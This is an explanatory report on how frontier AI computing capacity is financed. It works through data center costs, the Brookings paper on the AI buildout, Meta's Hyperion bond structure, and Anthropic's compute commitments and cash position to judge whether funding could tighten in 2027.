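# If AI funding tightens in 2027: what it would mean for the growth of frontier computing power

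## How is the computing power behind frontier AI paid for?

Frontier AI models are the most capable models of their day. Developing one and serving it to users takes an enormous amount of computing power, usually called *compute*. Specialised chips provide it in data centers, which are large buildings that house many computers and supply them with large amounts of electricity. The companies that develop the models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs.

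OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, and the companies they rent from have often borrowed to build it. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, a paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that investment in American AI data centers will total about $10.3 trillion over 2025–2032. Whether the money could run short in 2027, and how that would affect AI progress, depends a good deal on who has promised to pay whom.

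### Why people count compute in gigawatts

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centers by satellite, uses "compute" to mean the capacity of the AI-specialised chips at a site, excluding ordinary servers. Most of these chips are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or rival designs such as Google's TPUs. IFP, a think tank, explains that the industry measures data centers by the power they consume. Chip counts are hard to compare because a new chip may do several times the work of the one before. Floor area is also a poor measure, since a rack of traditional servers draws 5 to 10 kilowatts and a rack of current AI chips draws well over 100. Power is also the resource a new site is most likely to lack.

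A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts running in November 2026. That figure covers only the computing equipment, while other sources count all the power a site draws, including cooling. The difference matters when comparing prices per gigawatt. A gigawatt of newer chips also does more calculation than a gigawatt of older ones.

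Labs use compute for research experiments, training runs and inference. Experiments come first and are mostly smaller than a training run. In them, researchers try out methods and discard many of them. A training run is the computation that produces one model. Inference is running a finished model to answer users or carry out tasks. Customers pay for inference, but a lab pays for experiments and training runs in advance, in the hope of a model that will sell.

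### What one campus costs

Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, bases his analysis on a representative campus that draws 200 megawatts, about as much electricity as 170,000 American households use.

| Part of the campus | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $2.2 billion | 200 megawatts at about $11 million each |
| Extra power infrastructure | $0.4 billion | Substations, transmission upgrades, grid connection |
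| Computing equipment | $5.6 billion | 70% of the 200 megawatts, at about $40 million each |
| Total | $8.2 billion | |

The bases come from an earlier draft that Van Nieuwerburgh circulated in March 2026. The September version calculates the same $5.6 billion from the number of racks. Cooling and other overheads take a sixth of the 200 megawatts, leaving 166.7 for computing. That is enough for about 1,170 racks of Nvidia's GB300 chips at roughly 142 kilowatts each. At $4 million a rack, the chips and their housing cost nearly $4.7 billion. In *Data Centers*, the slides for a March talk, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) allocated 70% of the equipment budget to GPU servers, 15% to the network that joins them, and the rest to storage, control computers and assembly.

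Five such campuses make a gigawatt, hence the paper's figure of $41 billion per gigawatt. Other estimates vary widely. The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality* cites $36 billion from analysts at Bernstein and $60 billion to $80 billion from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia. The Information puts Huang's figure at "as much as $50 billion". Some of the spread comes from which power is counted. If one counts only the computing equipment's power, as Epoch AI does, Van Nieuwerburgh's campus works out at about $49 billion per gigawatt. Some of it also comes from the choice of equipment. Had the March draft filled all 200 megawatts with GPUs at $40 million per megawatt, the result would have been $53 billion per gigawatt. The $41 billion is best taken as a middling figure that could easily be a quarter too low for a site packed with the newest chips.

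Building and power make up just under a third of Van Nieuwerburgh's total, near the bottom of the 30% to 50% range that *Financing the Data Center Boom*, by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, gives for data centers in general. AI has increased the share of spending that goes to chips.

### One dollar through the chain

Anthropic has paid for computing power with revenue from its Claude models and money from investors. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on compute, about 48% of its $11.6 billion in revenue, according to Forlini (2026) in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. In 2025, compute and infrastructure cost 160% of its revenue, as Global Data Center Hub (2026) calculated from the company's stock-market filing in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Investors covered the difference by buying stakes in the company.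 Anthropic has now raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion in hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

The lab's customers have signed few commitments. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) suggests that the lab has fixed bills, while its customers can leave at any time.

The 48 cents go next to whoever runs the machines. This is often a hyperscaler, one of the very large technology companies that build data centers (Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle), but it may be a neocloud, a younger company such as CoreWeave or Fluidstack whose main business is renting out AI chips. The lab signs a compute commitment, a contract to pay for capacity in future years, often on "take-or-pay" terms, which means it owes the money whether or not it uses the machines. Anthropic's commitments of all kinds had reached $900.9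 billion by its November filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Anthropic owns hardly any of what it is paying for. In the first half of 2026 it spent $482 million on property and equipment, and at the end of June it had $321.4 billion of signed leases that had not yet started.

The money then splits between the building and the chips. If a hyperscaler owns both and paid for them out of its profits, it passes little of the money on, apart from what it owes on its own bonds. Otherwise, part goes as rent to the owner of the building and part goes to the owner of the chips. A chip supplier such as Nvidia or Broadcom is normally paid on delivery, and the buyer then owes any lenders.

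Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces the full chain of financing behind the Lake Mariner data center. TeraWulf, a developer, provided the site and the power connection. Project companies that TeraWulf set up own the buildings and owe the $3.2 billion borrowed to construct them. Fluidstack signed a ten-year lease and owes these companies rent, and Anthropic pays Fluidstack. The chips are financed separately, with a different owner and different lenders, under a five-year lease that Anthropic signed directly.

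The tenant signs a lease first. The owner uses the signed lease to borrow from lenders, then builds, and rent begins only as each building is ready. Most of what customers pay in 2027 will therefore go towards machines financed a year or more earlier. New construction depends on how much lenders expect customers to spend.

Lenders' confidence depends heavily on who signs the lease. OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating. Microsoft has the highest possible rating, Oracle is near the bottom of "investment grade" (the band that cautious lenders accept), and CoreWeave is below it. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the labs as in effect renting the hyperscalers' balance sheets along with their computers. The companies in the chain also have overlapping roles. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, hold stakes in it, compete with it and buy its models, so some of the money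 moving down the chain originally came from the bottom of it.

### The vocabulary of the deals

Most of the terms come from Van Nieuwerburgh's main example, Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. It will have about 2 gigawatts of capacity and should open in 2029.

*Equity* is ownership, and its holder receives whatever remains after the debts are paid, which may be nothing. Meta sold 80% of the equity in its Hyperion campus to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. *Debt* is money that the borrower must repay on fixed terms, however the business performs. The joint venture borrowed $27 billion from bond investors in October 2025 at 6.58% interest, which covers about 90% of the project. A *special-purpose vehicle* is a company created for one transaction, which owns the asset and owes the debt. Hyperion's borrowing runs through several of these companies, so the lenders have a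 claim on the campus and its rent but cannot simply demand repayment from Meta. A *lease* is a contract to pay to use something that another party owns, and Meta has signed five consecutive four-year leases for the campus.

Meta can walk away when any of the four-year leases ends. The lenders wanted twenty years of certainty, so Meta gave them a guarantee as well. If it leaves, the owners sell the campus, and Meta pays

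max(0, *G* − *S*)

where *G* is a minimum value written into the contract and *S* is the sale price. With a minimum of, say, $20 billion and a sale at $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion.

A *backstop* is a promise by a stronger company to cover part of the loss if a tenant or borrower stops paying. Google backstops Fluidstack's rent at Lake Mariner because Google gains when more of its TPUs go into service. *Private credit* means loans from investment funds and insurers rather than from banks or the public bond markets. For example, funds managed by Apollo led the lending for Anthropic's leased chips. There is no firm total for private credit in AI infrastructure, but Stefan Hepp, in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, estimates about $200 billion.

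Hyperion's arrangement costs Meta more than ordinary borrowing, but it keeps the debt off Meta's own accounts. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that Meta could have issued the same debt itself at an interest rate at least one percentage point lower. By that estimate, the higher rate adds over $5 billion in interest over the life of the bond, and Meta pays this extra interest through its rent.

### Why chips make poor collateral

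A lender who is not repaid takes the asset and sells it. A building is tolerable security because its shell, and above all its grid connection, should still be worth something decades later. By contrast, Van Nieuwerburgh puts the useful life of GPUs at four to six years, with little resale value at the end. Chicago Booth's Hepp is more pessimistic, saying that faster chips displace old ones every two or three years and that no one yet knows what a used chip is worth.

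The short life raises the yearly bill. To recover the price of an asset over *n* years, with a return of *r* on the money tied up in it, the owner must collect each year the price multiplied by

*r* / (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*)

Epoch AI puts this factor at 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for buildings in its cost model of a one-gigawatt data center. At those rates, the computing equipment in the 200-megawatt campus has to bring in about $1.3 billion a year, and the building and power works about $0.3 billion. The equipment is two-thirds of the purchase price but four-fifths of the annual cost. The annual cost depends heavily on how long the equipment is assumed to last. Epoch AI's modeled data center would cost about $8.5 billion a year to own and run on its central assumptions, $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years, and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

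What a lender can recover also depends on when it has to sell. Lenders take back chips when a lab or a neocloud cannot pay, and if several fail together, a great many used chips reach the market. People in the industry answer that "compute is compute", and that with capacity so short, some other customer would gladly take the machines. That seems right if a single company fails through its own mistakes, but it is much less reassuring if demand for AI falls generally, since the other customers would then have spare machines too.

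Developers often fit out data center buildings for one generation of cooling and power equipment, and refitting is expensive. Some of Anthropic's power contracts run for 20 years and its chip leases for five, so whoever finances a gas plant for the site is relying on the tenant to keep paying through several generations of hardware. Despite these risks, lenders will wait decades for repayment on a building, while on chips they want repayment within a few years, a backstop from a company like Broadcom, or a higher interest rate.

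### When a financing squeeze binds

A financing squeeze is a period in which companies cannot raise enough money on acceptable terms to pay for the compute they have planned. The squeeze *binds* when companies cancel or delay planned capacity for lack of money, even though they have, or could get, the power, chips and customers for it.

Higher borrowing costs alone do not meet that definition. Meta accepted an extra percentage point on the financing for Hyperion, and construction continued. A late data center does not always meet it either. A grid connection takes four years on average, according to Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, and a campus without one would be late however much its owner could borrow. Funding would clearly be the binding constraint if a finished building had power and a lab wanting to use it, but stood empty because no one would lend money for the chips.

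Opinions differ on whether a funding shortage is close. In August 2026, Epoch AI judged financing unlikely to be the binding constraint in the near term, after tracing nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. The Information, introducing a panel with executives from Nebius and CoreWeave, called capital "the primary bottleneck". They may be describing different borrowers. Anthropic's lenders could rely on backing from Google and Broadcom. A neocloud with a weak credit rating has to borrow on much worse terms, and could run out of money while the labs still had plenty.

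When funding and customers are both short, it is hard to tell from outside which shortage stopped a project, because lenders usually pull back when they doubt that the customers will be there. A sensible test is whether customers would still have paid enough to cover the cost of the capacity. If so, and nobody would lend, the constraint was funding. Otherwise the project lacked customers, and easier credit would only have delayed the loss. Sorting real cancellations this way will take time, since Hepp expects trouble in AI lending to emerge gradually, through failed refinancings, weaker fundraising and delayed projects.

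## What does the Brookings paper say, and does it warn about 2027?

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates what AI data centers will cost the United States up to 2032, shows that spending has outgrown the cash coming in at the largest technology companies, and asks who carries the risk once outside investors pay for the rest. He does not warn that OpenAI and Anthropic will run short of cash in 2027, although people sometimes cite the paper for that claim.

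He circulated one draft in March 2026 and presented another at the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity conference in late September. The National Bureau of Economic Research issued the paper as working paper 35865 on 5 October. Brookings states that its publications give only their authors' views, so it does not vouch for his estimates.

### How the total reaches $10.3 trillion

Van Nieuwerburgh starts from a pipeline of 509 gigawatts of planned capacity, according to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms Face a Projected $93.4 Billion Cash Flow Gap in 2026*. He estimates that developers will complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032, including some that opened in 2025 and 2026, and another 118 gigawatts later. That is about three-fifths of the pipeline, so he apparently expects that the rest will not be built.

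He then applies a price of $41 billion per gigawatt for 2025 and raises it by 4% a year. In Brookings' podcast *The $10 trillion question*, he explained the increase by saying that better chips do more calculation per watt, but the newest racks may keep getting more expensive, and labs respond to cheaper computation by using more of it. 许 summarised the podcast and translated part of it into Chinese in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

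At the 2025 price, 183 gigawatts would cost $7.5 trillion. The other $2.8 trillion comes from the rising price per gigawatt and from money spent by 2032 on campuses that open after that year. If developers pay for a typical gigawatt around 2029, the price rise adds about $1.3 trillion and the later campuses about $1.5 trillion, though this split is only a rough reconstruction.

The March calculation was much simpler: 200 gigawatts multiplied by $41 billion.

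| | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| US capacity added by 2032 | 200 gigawatts | 183 gigawatts |
| Capacity completed later | Not counted | 118 gigawatts |
| Cost per gigawatt | $41 billion throughout | $41 billion in 2025, rising 4% a year |
| Total investment, 2025–2032 | $8.2 trillion | $10.3 trillion |
| Average share of GDP | 2.8% | 3.63% |

The later version therefore has fewer gigawatts but a dollar total that is a quarter higher. Most of the $2 trillion increase over six months comes from a change in method rather than growth in the boom itself. The GDP share rose for nearly the same reason. Scaling the March figure up to the new total gives 3.5%, and the remaining tenth of a point seems to come from assuming slightly slower economic growth. Even if AI pushed real growth up to 4% a year, the share would fall only to about 3%, according to the podcast.

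The paper's capacity projection looks weaker than its economic analysis. In March, data centers of all types in the United States totaled about 50 gigawatts, so adding 183 would more than quadruple capacity. At 170,000 homes per 200 megawatts, the new campuses would use as much electricity as about 155 million homes, or roughly every home in the country. Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledges that shortages of power and chips could hold the expansion below the projection. If they do, developers will also need less money each year, including 2027.

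His figures for earlier booms have also changed between versions. On the podcast he put American railroad investment at about 2.2% of GDP a year over 1870–1890, highways and telecoms at 1.1% each, canals at 0.66% and electrification at 0.5%. In March he had put railroads at 2.4%, highways at 1.6%, electrification at 1.1% and telecoms at 0.8%. He warned listeners not to treat the numbers as precise, because the old figures do not all measure the same thing and railroad investment exceeded 4% of GDP in some years.

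The railroad figure leaves out locomotives and rolling stock, while about two-thirds of the AI figure is computing equipment. AI spending on buildings and power works alone is about 1.15% of GDP a year, roughly half the railroad figure. Total AI spending is still higher each year than railroad spending was, but most of it buys machines that the owners will have to replace within about five years.

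### When spending passed cash flow

Capital expenditure is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, power equipment and chips. Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates from its ordinary operations before paying for those assets. As long as operating cash flow exceeds capital expenditure, a company can expand without outside funding.

Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that the combined capital expenditure of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. For 2026 he projects $800.5 billion, against operating cash flow of $707.1 billion, EconoTimes reports. That would be the first year in his figures in which the five companies' combined capital expenditure exceeds their operating cash flow.

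The $93.4 billion gap is about 12% of the year's spending, which is hardly an emergency for borrowers of this quality. Oracle is the exception, but the combined total obscures this because the other four companies are much stronger. The figures also cover all capital expenditure, including projects unrelated to AI, and exclude data centers that the companies lease. Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Moody's estimate that hyperscalers have signed about $970 billion of leases, of which $660 billion does not yet appear on their balance sheets. The companies also have to fund dividends and share buybacks from the same cash flow.

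Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* cites a separate estimate that the five largest hyperscalers will spend $1.09 trillion in 2027. To cover that, their operating cash flow would have to grow by 54% in one year from Van Nieuwerburgh's 2026 figure. That seems unlikely, so they will probably rely more on outside investors in 2027 than in 2026. His cash-flow figures imply little more than this about 2027.

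A company can take outside money without being in distress. In his March slides, Van Nieuwerburgh gave several other reasons for hyperscalers to rent: it is quicker than building, it leaves cash free for chips, and it protects a company that does not know how much compute it will need. Renting may also protect the share price. Investors value Meta as a fast-growing software company, and they might value it less highly if its accounts showed a lot of buildings and debt. He thinks the benefit to the share price far outweighs the extra interest.

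### Hyperion, step by step

Meta began building the Hyperion campus in December 2024 as its sole owner. Beignet, the joint venture it later formed with Blue Owl, sold $27.3 billion of bonds against assets of $30.425 billion. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, this was the largest investment-grade corporate bond issue in American history. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta's own rating.

The bonds fall due in 2049, when the last of Meta's leases ends. Until the campus opens, Meta bears the cost of delays and overruns. At each renewal date, it can give up part or all of the campus. Meta guarantees a minimum value, which the parties set high enough to repay the bondholders.

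Meta is most likely to leave when it needs less compute, which is also when other buyers would probably offer the least for a data center. The guarantee would then cost Meta the most when conditions were already hurting its business. Lenders also have to trust that Meta will still be able to pay in the 2030s and 2040s.

Neither promise has to appear in full on Meta's balance sheet. Under American accounting rules, Meta records the later leases only if renewal is at least 70% likely, and it records the guarantee only if it will probably have to pay. Suppose Meta puts the chance of renewing at 60% and the chance of leaving at 40%. It then records neither the later leases nor the guarantee, although it is certain to either renew or leave. Van Nieuwerburgh calls this a "probability vacuum". He says he sees no fraud or rule-breaking in it, and that he objects to the rules themselves.

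In the slides, he puts the bond's yield 1.2 percentage points above that of Meta's ordinary debt and the total extra interest at $5.7 billion. The extra interest would be about $330 million in the first full year and would shrink as the venture repays the debt.

Investors soon decided the bond was a bargain and bid its price up from $100 to $110, which lowered its yield from 6.58% to 5.68%. The fund manager PIMCO, which had bought nearly $18 billion of the issue, made about $2 billion. By March the price had slipped to $106. A bond would not normally rise that much if its borrower were short of lenders, though Meta is a much safer borrower than most companies building data centers.

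### Why a fall of a tenth wipes out the owners

Subtracting the debt from the value of the assets leaves $3.125 billion of equity, and Blue Owl's 80% of that is exactly the $2.5 billion it paid. Lenders have first claim on whatever the campus is worth, so the owners absorb the first losses:

equity = max(0, *V* − *D*)

where *V* is the value of the assets and *D* is the debt. With *D* fixed at $27.3 billion, and ignoring Meta's guarantee, the losses fall as follows.

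| Fall in value | Campus is worth | Owners' equity | Lenders' shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $30.4 billion | $3.1 billion | None |
| 5% | $28.9 billion | $1.6 billion | None |
| 10.3% | $27.3 billion | None | None |
| 20% | $24.3 billion | None | $3.0 billion |

A 5% fall in the value of the assets costs the owners about half their money. Van Nieuwerburgh puts Meta's own debt at 25% of its assets at book value, so those assets would have to lose three-quarters of their value to wipe out its shareholders. Lenders often provide 70% to 80% of the cost of an ordinary data center project, so a fall of 20% to 30% would wipe out its owners.

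Income matters as well as resale value. The Hyperion venture expects to bring in about 1.15 times what it owes its lenders, according to 许, so a drop in income of around 13% would leave it unable to pay them in full. Neither income nor resale value is likely to become a problem while Meta keeps paying rent, but both would become one much sooner at a project with similar debt and a weaker tenant.

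If the owners of a campus lost their entire investment, its computers would keep running, because the lenders could take over the campus and go on renting it out. Compute growth would suffer later, when investors who had lost everything on one campus declined to put up the equity for the next.

### What else could go wrong, and how much revenue it would take

Many large campuses have a single tenant. If demand for compute fell, a hyperscaler could move its work into buildings it owns and leave the rented ones, so landlords would suffer more than the fall in demand alone would suggest. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that the tenants depend on a few AI developers. Trouble at one developer could therefore hurt several landlords and their lenders at once.

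Newer equipment could make a data center obsolete before its owner has repaid the debt. A campus can also open late because the grid connection or the chips are delayed, and lenders would then go without the rent they were counting on. Some lenders make data center loans to sell them on, which gives them less reason to check the borrower carefully. The Brookings paper found that shares in data center landlords, which used to move about half as much as the stock market, now move about as much, a sign that investors already see more risk.

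All of these risks get worse if revenue is lower than expected. EconoTimes reports his estimate that the new capacity would need about $3.7 trillion of revenue a year to earn a 10% return, assuming no borrowing. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, puts that revenue at roughly 9% of GDP.

The calculation assumes that running costs take half of revenue, leaving about $1.85 trillion a year. That is far more than 10% of the investment because the owners also have to recover the cost of chips that wear out quickly. At a 10% return, equipment that lasts five years must bring in 26% of its price each year, and a building that lasts twenty years must bring in 12%. The average, weighted by their shares of a campus, is about 22%. Applying that rate to the $7.5 trillion to $8.8 trillion cost of the completed capacity gives $1.6 trillion to $1.9 trillion a year, so his number looks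 reasonable given its assumptions.

Under other assumptions about margins and rates of return, the requirement ranges from $2.29 trillion to $6.72 trillion. It applies once all the modeled capacity is running, so it cannot be used as a pass-or-fail test for the industry in 2027.

Two Stanford economists, Jared Bernstein and Ryan Cummings, do raise concerns about 2027. They found a gap of nearly $1 trillion between what six large companies have spent since 2024 and what they have earned from AI (Peck, 2026, *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase*). Peck writes that the companies would have to triple or quadruple their AI revenue in 2027 and every year for a decade. Tripling every year for ten years would multiply revenue by about 59,000, so Bernstein and Cummings presumably mean that revenue must reach three or four times its present level in 2027 and stay there. They expect investors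 to lose patience, though Cummings also thinks someone will eventually make trillions. Goldman Sachs also finds AI revenue below the break-even level but is more hopeful about the eventual return.

Van Nieuwerburgh does not predict a financial crisis. In March he wrote that it would be "premature" to say the sector poses the kind of systemic risk associated with past credit booms, and he repeated the point on the podcast. Before 2008, banks' investment vehicles paid for long-term mortgages with short-term borrowing and collapsed when they could not renew it. Hyperion's debt lasts as long as its leases, so it does not have that weakness.

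He is less sure who would bear the losses. By his preliminary count, companies have issued about $1.4 trillion of debt through such structures, and banks hold $700 billion to $800 billion of it. He says no one can measure whether a bust would look like 2001, when share prices collapsed but the banks survived, or like 2008, when the banks were damaged and credit became scarce across the economy. This matters for computing power because damaged banks would stop lending to sound projects as well as bad ones.

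### Higher rates, then too many data centers

Interest rates were rising when Van Nieuwerburgh spoke to reporters in September, but he did not expect them to deter much construction, saying the companies are "so gung-ho to build these things". Meta accepted a premium at Hyperion, which makes this plausible for the strongest builders. In the slides, he calls neoclouds and AI cloud companies the weakest link in the credit chain. For a neocloud that already pays high rates, another percentage point could determine whether a project goes ahead.

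He does expect a glut. He thinks that "sooner or later" there will be too many data centers and prices will collapse, as happens in every real estate cycle, and he sees no reason why AI should be different. Columbia Business School's *The data center dilemma* quotes him on how this usually happens: people get overexcited and take on too much debt, and some of the investments go bust, even when what they built is useful.

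Such a glut is close to the opposite of a financing squeeze, since builders have raised too much money and customers do not want all the machines. New construction falls in both cases, but in a glut existing compute gets cheaper, and a lab with cash could end up with more of it.

The slides describe one way funding could tighten sharply. Hyperscalers take on more debt and leases, rating agencies downgrade them, lenders charge more, and shareholders begin to value them as infrastructure companies. Each step raises the cost of the next data center. Van Nieuwerburgh gives no year for this, but he says revenue has to grow "in the near term" because the equipment lasts only about five years.

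Van Nieuwerburgh cites a 2025 study of data center finance by Arun, who worried about a "maturity wall", a large amount of debt that borrowers would have to repay or renew at about the same time. By the summer of 2026, Arun thought the wall had receded because long-dated bonds such as Hyperion's had given the largest hyperscalers more room, according to PREA Quarterly (2026). Arun still worries about chips that lose value faster than their leases run down. The change of view is modest evidence against a squeeze in 2027, at least for companies that can sell such bonds.

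### Where the 2027 date comes from

The March draft does not warn about 2027 or mention the year. The abstract and introduction of the September draft, where a finding that important would normally appear, contain no such warning either. Brown does not report such a date from his remarks to journalists, and 许 does not list one among the podcast's main points.

OpenAI and Anthropic are only a small part of the argument. In March Van Nieuwerburgh named them once, as examples of companies that could not support large-scale infrastructure financing on their own credit. He also mentioned financial stress among model developers as a shock that could spread through the industry. In the slides, under tenant risk, he considers the possibility that OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI "implodes", but gives no date or probability. He does not estimate how much cash OpenAI or Anthropic has or needs.

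A warning about 2027 comes from Sebastian Mallaby, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. He estimated in *The New York Times* that OpenAI could run out of cash by mid-2027, as *The 2027 Precipice* (2026) reported in January. According to it-daily, the warning is based on OpenAI burning through roughly $8 billion in 2025 and as much as $40 billion a year by 2028.

it-daily describes this outcome as insolvency, which goes further than running through the cash in hand. A company that spends its reserves can carry on if investors or lenders supply more, and the labs have so far relied on them to do so. Mallaby's estimate is also almost a year old, so it needs checking against what OpenAI now earns, spends and owes.

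## How much money must OpenAI and Anthropic find in 2027?

Anthropic already has enough cash to pay for the compute it has committed to in 2027, even if its revenue stops growing. OpenAI still spends about twice what it earns. If recent trends continue, it will lose between $40 billion and $85 billion in 2027, and investors or lenders will have to cover whatever its savings don't cover.

Anthropic's figures are much more reliable than OpenAI's, because Anthropic had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, and most of what outsiders know about its finances comes from documents it has shown investors.

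### What Anthropic earns and holds

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, twelve times what it had been a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% in the second quarter. Mowshowitz partly attributes the slowdown to customers disliking several Claude models while being impressed by OpenAI's Astra, and expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

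Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. It mainly blames $5.0 billion of compute that it rented on short-term contracts, at much higher prices than it pays under multi-year ones. It also recorded $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a donation-matching program. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

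Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that compute and infrastructure cost $9.86 billion in the quarter, or 58% of revenue. Roughly half of that went on the short-term contracts. These costs had fallen from about twice revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, according to Zinner (2026) in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The share fell because revenue grew faster than the compute Anthropic had ordered in advance. By the summer, demand had outgrown that compute, and Anthropic had to pay more for extra machines.

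At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments, and could draw another $14.8 billion of credit. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had received, before fees, $91.6 billion from its stock-market listing and $26.0 billion from a separate sale of shares to seven technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and Broadcom. Together with the September cash and investments, these sums come to about $249 billion.

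Anthropic also reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026. Nearly all of it was an accounting loss on notes that investors could convert into shares, because the notes became more valuable as the company's value rose. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash flow over the same six months at a positive $3.9 billion.

### Why $901 billion is not next year's bill

Press reports of what Anthropic has promised to spend varied widely within three weeks. In late October, Forlini reported $542 billion to $567 billion, and on the same day Kahn reported as much as $750 billion after adding chip leases. The November filings listed $895.4 billion and then $900.9 billion. The reports counted different contracts, and Anthropic was still signing new ones.

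None of these totals shows how much is due in 2027. EconoTimes reports that the payments in the last of the filings are spread over nearly two decades.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $70.7 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

If payments rise in a straight line until 2030, they would total about $76 billion in calendar 2027, nearly double the $39 billion a year that Anthropic was spending on compute in the third quarter.

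The payments start small because a supplier cannot charge for machines it has not delivered. Microsoft's contract lets Anthropic cancel any block of capacity that Microsoft has failed to deliver. In October, Microsoft told investors that some of the chips it rents from other companies were running late. A delay like this postpones Anthropic's bill but may not save much money, because Anthropic has to rent replacement machines at short notice if customers are waiting. It spent the extra $5.0 billion this way.

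Some of the commitments may never fall due. In *Anthropic, Amended*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) counts $213.8 billion, nearly a quarter of the total, that either depends on a supplier finding financing, facilities or approvals, or comes with a right to terminate. Only $4.3 billion of it falls due before October 2027. In a financing squeeze, some suppliers would be unable to borrow, so Anthropic would owe less but also get less compute than it expected.

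Most of the money promised to the big cloud companies is much harder to get out of. Anthropic owes at least $121.3 billion to Google by July 2033, $110.0 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and $44.9 billion to Microsoft by June 2033. If it uses less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it pays the difference. It can cancel the Amazon contract only if Amazon seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. Sean calculates that the three minimums, spread evenly, come to about $34 billion a year, or about half of what Anthropic owes in the coming year.

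SpaceX is the main exception. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 under the first of their deals, but either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors estimates that two SpaceX agreements will cost about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. The earliest Anthropic can give notice is January 2027 for one and March for the other, so it could be out of both by the end of May.

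This lets Anthropic cut as much as $37 billion from its yearly costs, but it would lose the machines. SpaceX has the same right to leave, and if SpaceX wanted the chips for its own models, Anthropic could lose a large amount of compute in the spring, before the data centers meant to replace it have opened.

Because of the right to leave, the $70.7 billion may include SpaceX payments only up to the earliest exit dates. Cape Fear Advisors expect the longer-term contracts to cost $45.8 billion in the year to September 2027. The filing current at the time of that estimate gave a total of $69.8 billion. Payments to SpaceX probably make up much of the $24 billion difference, because paying for both agreements up to the earliest exit dates would cost about $22 billion at full delivery. If the total does stop at those dates, keeping the SpaceX machines for the whole year would add roughly $15 billion.

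### How much of its revenue Anthropic owes

The coverage ratio compares a year's compute bill with the revenue available to pay it:

coverage ratio = compute payments due in the year ÷ revenue in the year

A lower ratio is safer. At 100%, a lab would spend all its revenue on compute, leaving none for staff or other costs.

At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is about $68 billion a year. The $70.7 billion due in the first year is 104% of that, or 52% if revenue doubles. The first-year payment is lower than it would be under an even schedule because about half of the $895 billion is due after 2030. Equal annual payments would be 132% of current revenue if spread over ten years and 188% if spread over seven, or 66% and 94% if revenue doubled.

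Revenue is unlikely to stay flat, so the table includes several growth rates. It assumes that Anthropic's costs, excluding compute and the donation charges, stay at $5.7 billion a quarter, their level in the third quarter.

| Revenue change each quarter | Revenue, October 2026 to September 2027 | Coverage ratio | Surplus or shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 10% | $52 billion | 135% | $41 billion short |
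| No change | $68 billion | 104% | $26 billion short |
| Grows 10% | $87 billion | 82% | $7 billion short |
| Grows 20% | $109 billion | 65% | $16 billion over |

Even the worst of these would use only about a sixth of the $249 billion. Anthropic will probably spend more than the table allows for, because it is hiring and because a lab with growing demand would buy more compute than its contracts require. But it would have to overspend by a very large amount to run out of cash in 2027.

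But Anthropic's revenue is less certain than its bills. About 80% of revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by usage. As of June, customers had committed to only about $10.8 billion of future purchases, less than a sixth of the coming year's compute bill. Anthropic now offers discounts to customers who commit to a minimum over several years.

Prices could also fall. Kahn notes that the filing lists lower prices as a risk, and OpenAI has already made "aggressive price cuts" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). If Anthropic cut its prices by a third and usage didn't rise, its revenue would fall to $45 billion a year and the coverage ratio would rise to 156%.

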